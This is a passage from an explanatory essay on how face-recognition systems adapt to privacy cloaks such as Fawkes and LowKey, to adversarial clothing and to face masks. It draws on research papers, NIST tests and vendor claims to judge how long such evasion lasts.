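| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The middle row matters most for police searches, because investigators often look through a list of candidates. By that measure, Fawkes made almost no difference.

### How Azure learned to see through Fawkes

In 2020, Microsoft's Azure service failed to recognize the Fawkes co-author in any test photo, but a few months later it recognized three quarters of the photos of Fawkes users. *Reclaiming Data Agency in the Age of Ubiquitous Machine Learning* (Wenger, 2023) reports that Cherepanova's group wrote to the Fawkes team about six months after the team published its code to say that the tool no longer worked on Azure. The team confirmed this and inferred that Microsoft had used the code to train its model against such cloaks. When the team made cloaks with a private surrogate that Microsoft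 could not have seen, they still worked.

The test with the private surrogate supports this explanation but does not prove it, and Microsoft does not seem to have confirmed it. Fawkes also did badly on Amazon in the LowKey tests, and Wenger does not suggest that Amazon trained against it. The first results may have been too good because they came from one person. Outsiders now have little chance of settling the question because Microsoft has restricted access to its face service.

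Hoan Ton-That, the head of Clearview AI, said in 2020 that the company could train on Fawkes photos to improve its model. In UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Ben Zhao, a leader of the Fawkes project, replied that this would corrupt Clearview's model, because the company would not know which of a user's photos were cloaked. Ton-That offered no test of his claim, but Zhao's objection turned out to be wrong, because a company can make its own cloaked photos of people it already knows.

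### Training on the tool's output

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) cloaked public photos of 265 celebrities with the two cloaking tools and trained a recognizer to give the original and cloaked photos of a person the same name. Then they cloaked all the stored photos of a different celebrity, left other people's photos unaltered, and tried to recognize that celebrity in new photos. They repeated this with 20 celebrities.

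The ordinary recognizer got 55 to 77 per cent of the new photos wrong when the stored ones were cloaked, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected people. The recognizer given extra training made no more errors on protected people than on the average person. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the extra training, because the researchers started from a version that the Fawkes team had already adversarially trained, unlike the ordinary recognizer.

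Defending face recognition against cloaked photos is easier than defending a detector against patterned clothes, because people cannot change the cloaked photos that a company has already collected. An evader who wears patterned clothes can redesign the pattern against the hardened detector.

Cloaked photos are also easy to detect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small classifier on photos of 25 people, and it separated cloaked from ordinary photos of 20 other people with over 99 per cent accuracy. A company could use it to discard cloaked photos. The researchers also warn that police might take an interest in people who try to hide.

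### Waiting for a better model

A company that knows nothing about cloaking can also defeat it by running the old photos through a newer recognizer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the cloaking tools on seven recognizers.

| Tool | Released | Worked against | Failed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | Its own surrogate | All the others |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Its own surrogate and several older recognizers | MagFace (March 2021), adapted CLIP (January 2021) |
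| LowKey | January 2021 | All the standard recognizers, including MagFace | Adapted CLIP |

The researchers adapted CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, to recognize faces. When the stored photos were cloaked with LowKey, it got 16 per cent of new photos wrong, about twice its usual error rate but far below the rates for the older recognizers.

Fawkes 1.0 came out a month after MagFace, and LowKey came out in the same month as CLIP, so these failures show that the cloaks did not transfer to new kinds of models, rather than that they became less effective over time. Only the first version of Fawkes failed against models released after it, and it hardly worked on older models either.

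A separate test on ordinary photographs gives better evidence for waiting. The researchers altered images to fool four classifiers from 2015, then tested the images on 14 later models. A classifier from the end of 2015 labelled only 8 per cent of the altered images correctly, compared with 76 per cent of the originals. One from 2018 managed 49 per cent, and a transformer from 2020 managed 57 per cent. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the attack nearly ineffective on the later models, but this overstates the result, because the transformer was still 26 percentage points less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. Later models tended to resist the attack better, which favours whoever can wait, though the newest were not always the most resistant.

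The robust models were slightly less accurate on ordinary faces, which might deter a company from using them. A company can avoid this loss of accuracy by running the robust model only when the accurate one finds no confident match. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary photos needed the second model, and overall accuracy was at least as good as MagFace's alone.

Updating the cloaking tool does not protect people who used an earlier version. Fawkes 1.0 completely fooled the recognizer it was designed to defeat. But when half of a user's stored photos were cloaked with version 0.3 and half with 1.0, that recognizer misidentified only 6 per cent of new photos.

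A single uncloaked photo among the cloaked ones also greatly weakens the protection. Most adults already have uncloaked photos online, and a company could use only pictures from before 2020. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore argue that only legislation can protect people from these companies. Their tests used ready-cropped celebrity photos, which made the company's task easier than it would be in practice, but this does not affect their argument that the company can adapt after people post their photos.

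### What the cloaking researchers replied

The Fawkes researchers admitted in 2020 that a later workaround might expose photos that people had already cloaked. *SoK* (2021), the group's survey of tools against face recognition, concluded that none gave strong protection against systems that keep changing, and that a company that continually adapts may eventually defeat the tools.

Wenger accepts this but argues that the tools still make unauthorised recognition more expensive, so a company looking for easy data may leave protected users alone. The tools were also meant to help until better technical and legal protection arrived. Wenger doesn't estimate how much a cloak costs a company, which makes the cost argument hard to judge. The experiments suggest that the extra cost per person is low, since training once on 265 celebrities also worked for people outside that group.

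Cilloni, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Ulixes*, agreed that corrupting a company's stored photos offers false security, and proposed instead to cloak the photo that somebody is trying to identify. This method works even if the company already has uncloaked photos of the person. But the company can keep a photo it fails to identify and try again when it has a better model.

In results from 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues found that a standard photo attack worked far less often on newer open recognizers than on older ones, which supports the case for waiting. Updating a cloaking tool can help protect photos that users have not yet posted, but not those that companies already hold.

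A tool could also give each user a secret way of making cloaks, so that training on one person's photos would not help with another's. Fawkes 1.0 added some randomness by varying the surrogate it used, according to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023). But the software was public, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues could train on its output. They regard truly secret variation as an unsolved problem, and say it would still leave users exposed to better models. noRecognition's individual clothing patterns are a similar idea and have the same weakness if somebody keeps the video.

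### Does the argument apply to clothing?

With live cameras, the order is reversed, because the operator has already installed its software when the evader decides what to wear. If a pattern stops working, the evader can stop wearing it, but can't withdraw a photo from Clearview's servers. For this reason, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that disguises worn in front of the camera favour the wearer.

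That advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a passer-by gets no sign that the pattern has stopped working. A vendor can also train on the design of a shirt on public sale, which puts the shirt's maker in much the same position as the Fawkes team.

Stored video removes most of the remaining difference. If the system misses the wearer, the operator loses the chance to send a patrol to the square in time, but can still search the video later with software that did not exist when the evader chose the shirt. The evader therefore has to avoid recognition by every model that anyone runs on the video before it is deleted.

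A disguise's chance of lasting therefore depends heavily on how long the operator keeps the pictures. If a new model had a one in five chance each year of defeating a particular disguise, the disguise would have a 98 per cent chance (0.8^(1/12)) of surviving the 30 days for which Flock keeps data by default. A cloaked photo that stayed in a company's database for ten years would have an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of surviving.

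Police search old footage for faces. After the G20 summit in Hamburg in July 2017, the city's police collected photos and video of the protests, including recordings from public transport and uploads from the public. They built a database of the faces and searched it for suspects. In December 2018, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, ordered the police to delete the face data, but a court overturned the order in 2019. British police routinely use what they call retrospective facial recognition, comparing stills from security cameras with custody photos after a crime.

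Someone who wore a disguise at the Hamburg protests would have had to fool software that police used on the pictures months later. These cases do not show that police rerun old searches whenever a better model comes out, though it would be technically possible.

Covering the face protects better against later searches than a computed pattern does, because a better recognizer may learn to ignore the pattern but cannot recover a nose and mouth that the camera never recorded. It can still learn to get more information from the eyes and forehead, and developers quickly trained recognizers to do this during the pandemic.

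### Face masks before and after

The US standards agency NIST regularly tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In July 2020 Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka published its first report on masks, which covered 89 algorithms from before mid-March. They used software to draw masks onto millions of photos, then tested whether each algorithm could tell if a masked face and an ordinary photo showed the same person. They set the threshold so that one in 100,000 pairs of strangers would match. A second report in November added 65 newer algorithms.

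| Algorithms | Faces | Same person wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, before mid-March 2020 | No mask | About 0.3% |
| Most accurate, before mid-March 2020 | Masked | About 5% |
| Many other good ones, before mid-March 2020 | Masked | 20–50% |
| Most accurate, later in 2020 | Masked | 2.4–5% |

Some developers cut their errors by up to a factor of ten between earlier and later submissions. The best results improved much less because they were already good. Even the lowest error rate for masked faces was about eight times the lowest for unmasked ones, so a few months of development did not eliminate the extra errors caused by hiding the lower face.

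NIST did not know which developers had trained on masked faces. Some of the improvement may have come from general progress, but a tenfold drop within months suggests that at least some developers had worked specifically on masks.

Masks that covered more of the nose caused more errors, and black masks caused more than light blue ones. When both photos showed masked faces, most algorithms mistook two strangers for the same person 10 to 100 times as often as when the stored photo showed a bare face. An operator that adapts by storing masked photos can therefore get more false matches.

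NIST's tests used photos of cooperative people, such as those taken at border crossings, with masks added digitally. Surveillance cameras often take worse pictures, and plain masks lowered recognition much more in the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues than in NIST's tests.

### Why masks are only a partial guide

Developers had a much stronger commercial reason to deal with masks than with patterned shirts, because phones and border gates stopped working properly.

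Masks were also easy to spot and imitate. Anyone could see who was wearing one, so nobody had to search the footage for people the system had missed. A developer could draw masks onto photos of people it could already name and train on the result. Vendors can do much the same with published patterns, but not with patterns they have never seen.

The most important difference is that nobody designed ordinary masks to fool a recognizer. A surgical mask stays the same when the software improves, whereas an evader with access to the new model can compute a new pattern to fool it. Masks therefore show how fast developers can adapt to a fixed change, but not whether they can keep up with an opponent who also adapts.

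The pandemic is a closer comparison for evaders without that access, because someone who wears the same printed hoodie for two years presents the same change to each new version of the software, as mask wearers did.

### NtechLab and the knitted hoodie

Vendors sometimes claim that adversarial clothing does not affect their products. NtechLab, a Russian face recognition company, made this claim about clothes by the Italian label Cap_able. The clothes' knitted patterns contain hidden animals and other shapes meant to divert the software from the wearer.

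Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that NtechLab ran its software on Cap_able's own promotional video and found the wearers' faces. This is plausible because the sweaters leave the face uncovered. But The Record's *Facial recognition’s latest foe* reports that Cap_able had tested its designs on YOLO, which may have been detecting people rather than faces.

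NtechLab's test therefore contradicts Cap_able's advertising, which promised protection from face recognition, but not the result Cap_able got with YOLO. The test shows only that the software found the faces, which is easier than identifying them. To test recognition, NtechLab would have had to match the wearers to other photos of them and compare the sweaters with plain ones.

Schneier worries that untested adversarial clothing is mostly "security theater", but NtechLab's answer rests on a weak test too. The company chose the test, ran it on its own product and had an interest in the outcome. It used a video its rival had made to show off the clothes, so at least it had not picked footage to make them fail. But the video does not test how the software performs with a distant camera, bad light or a face turned away.
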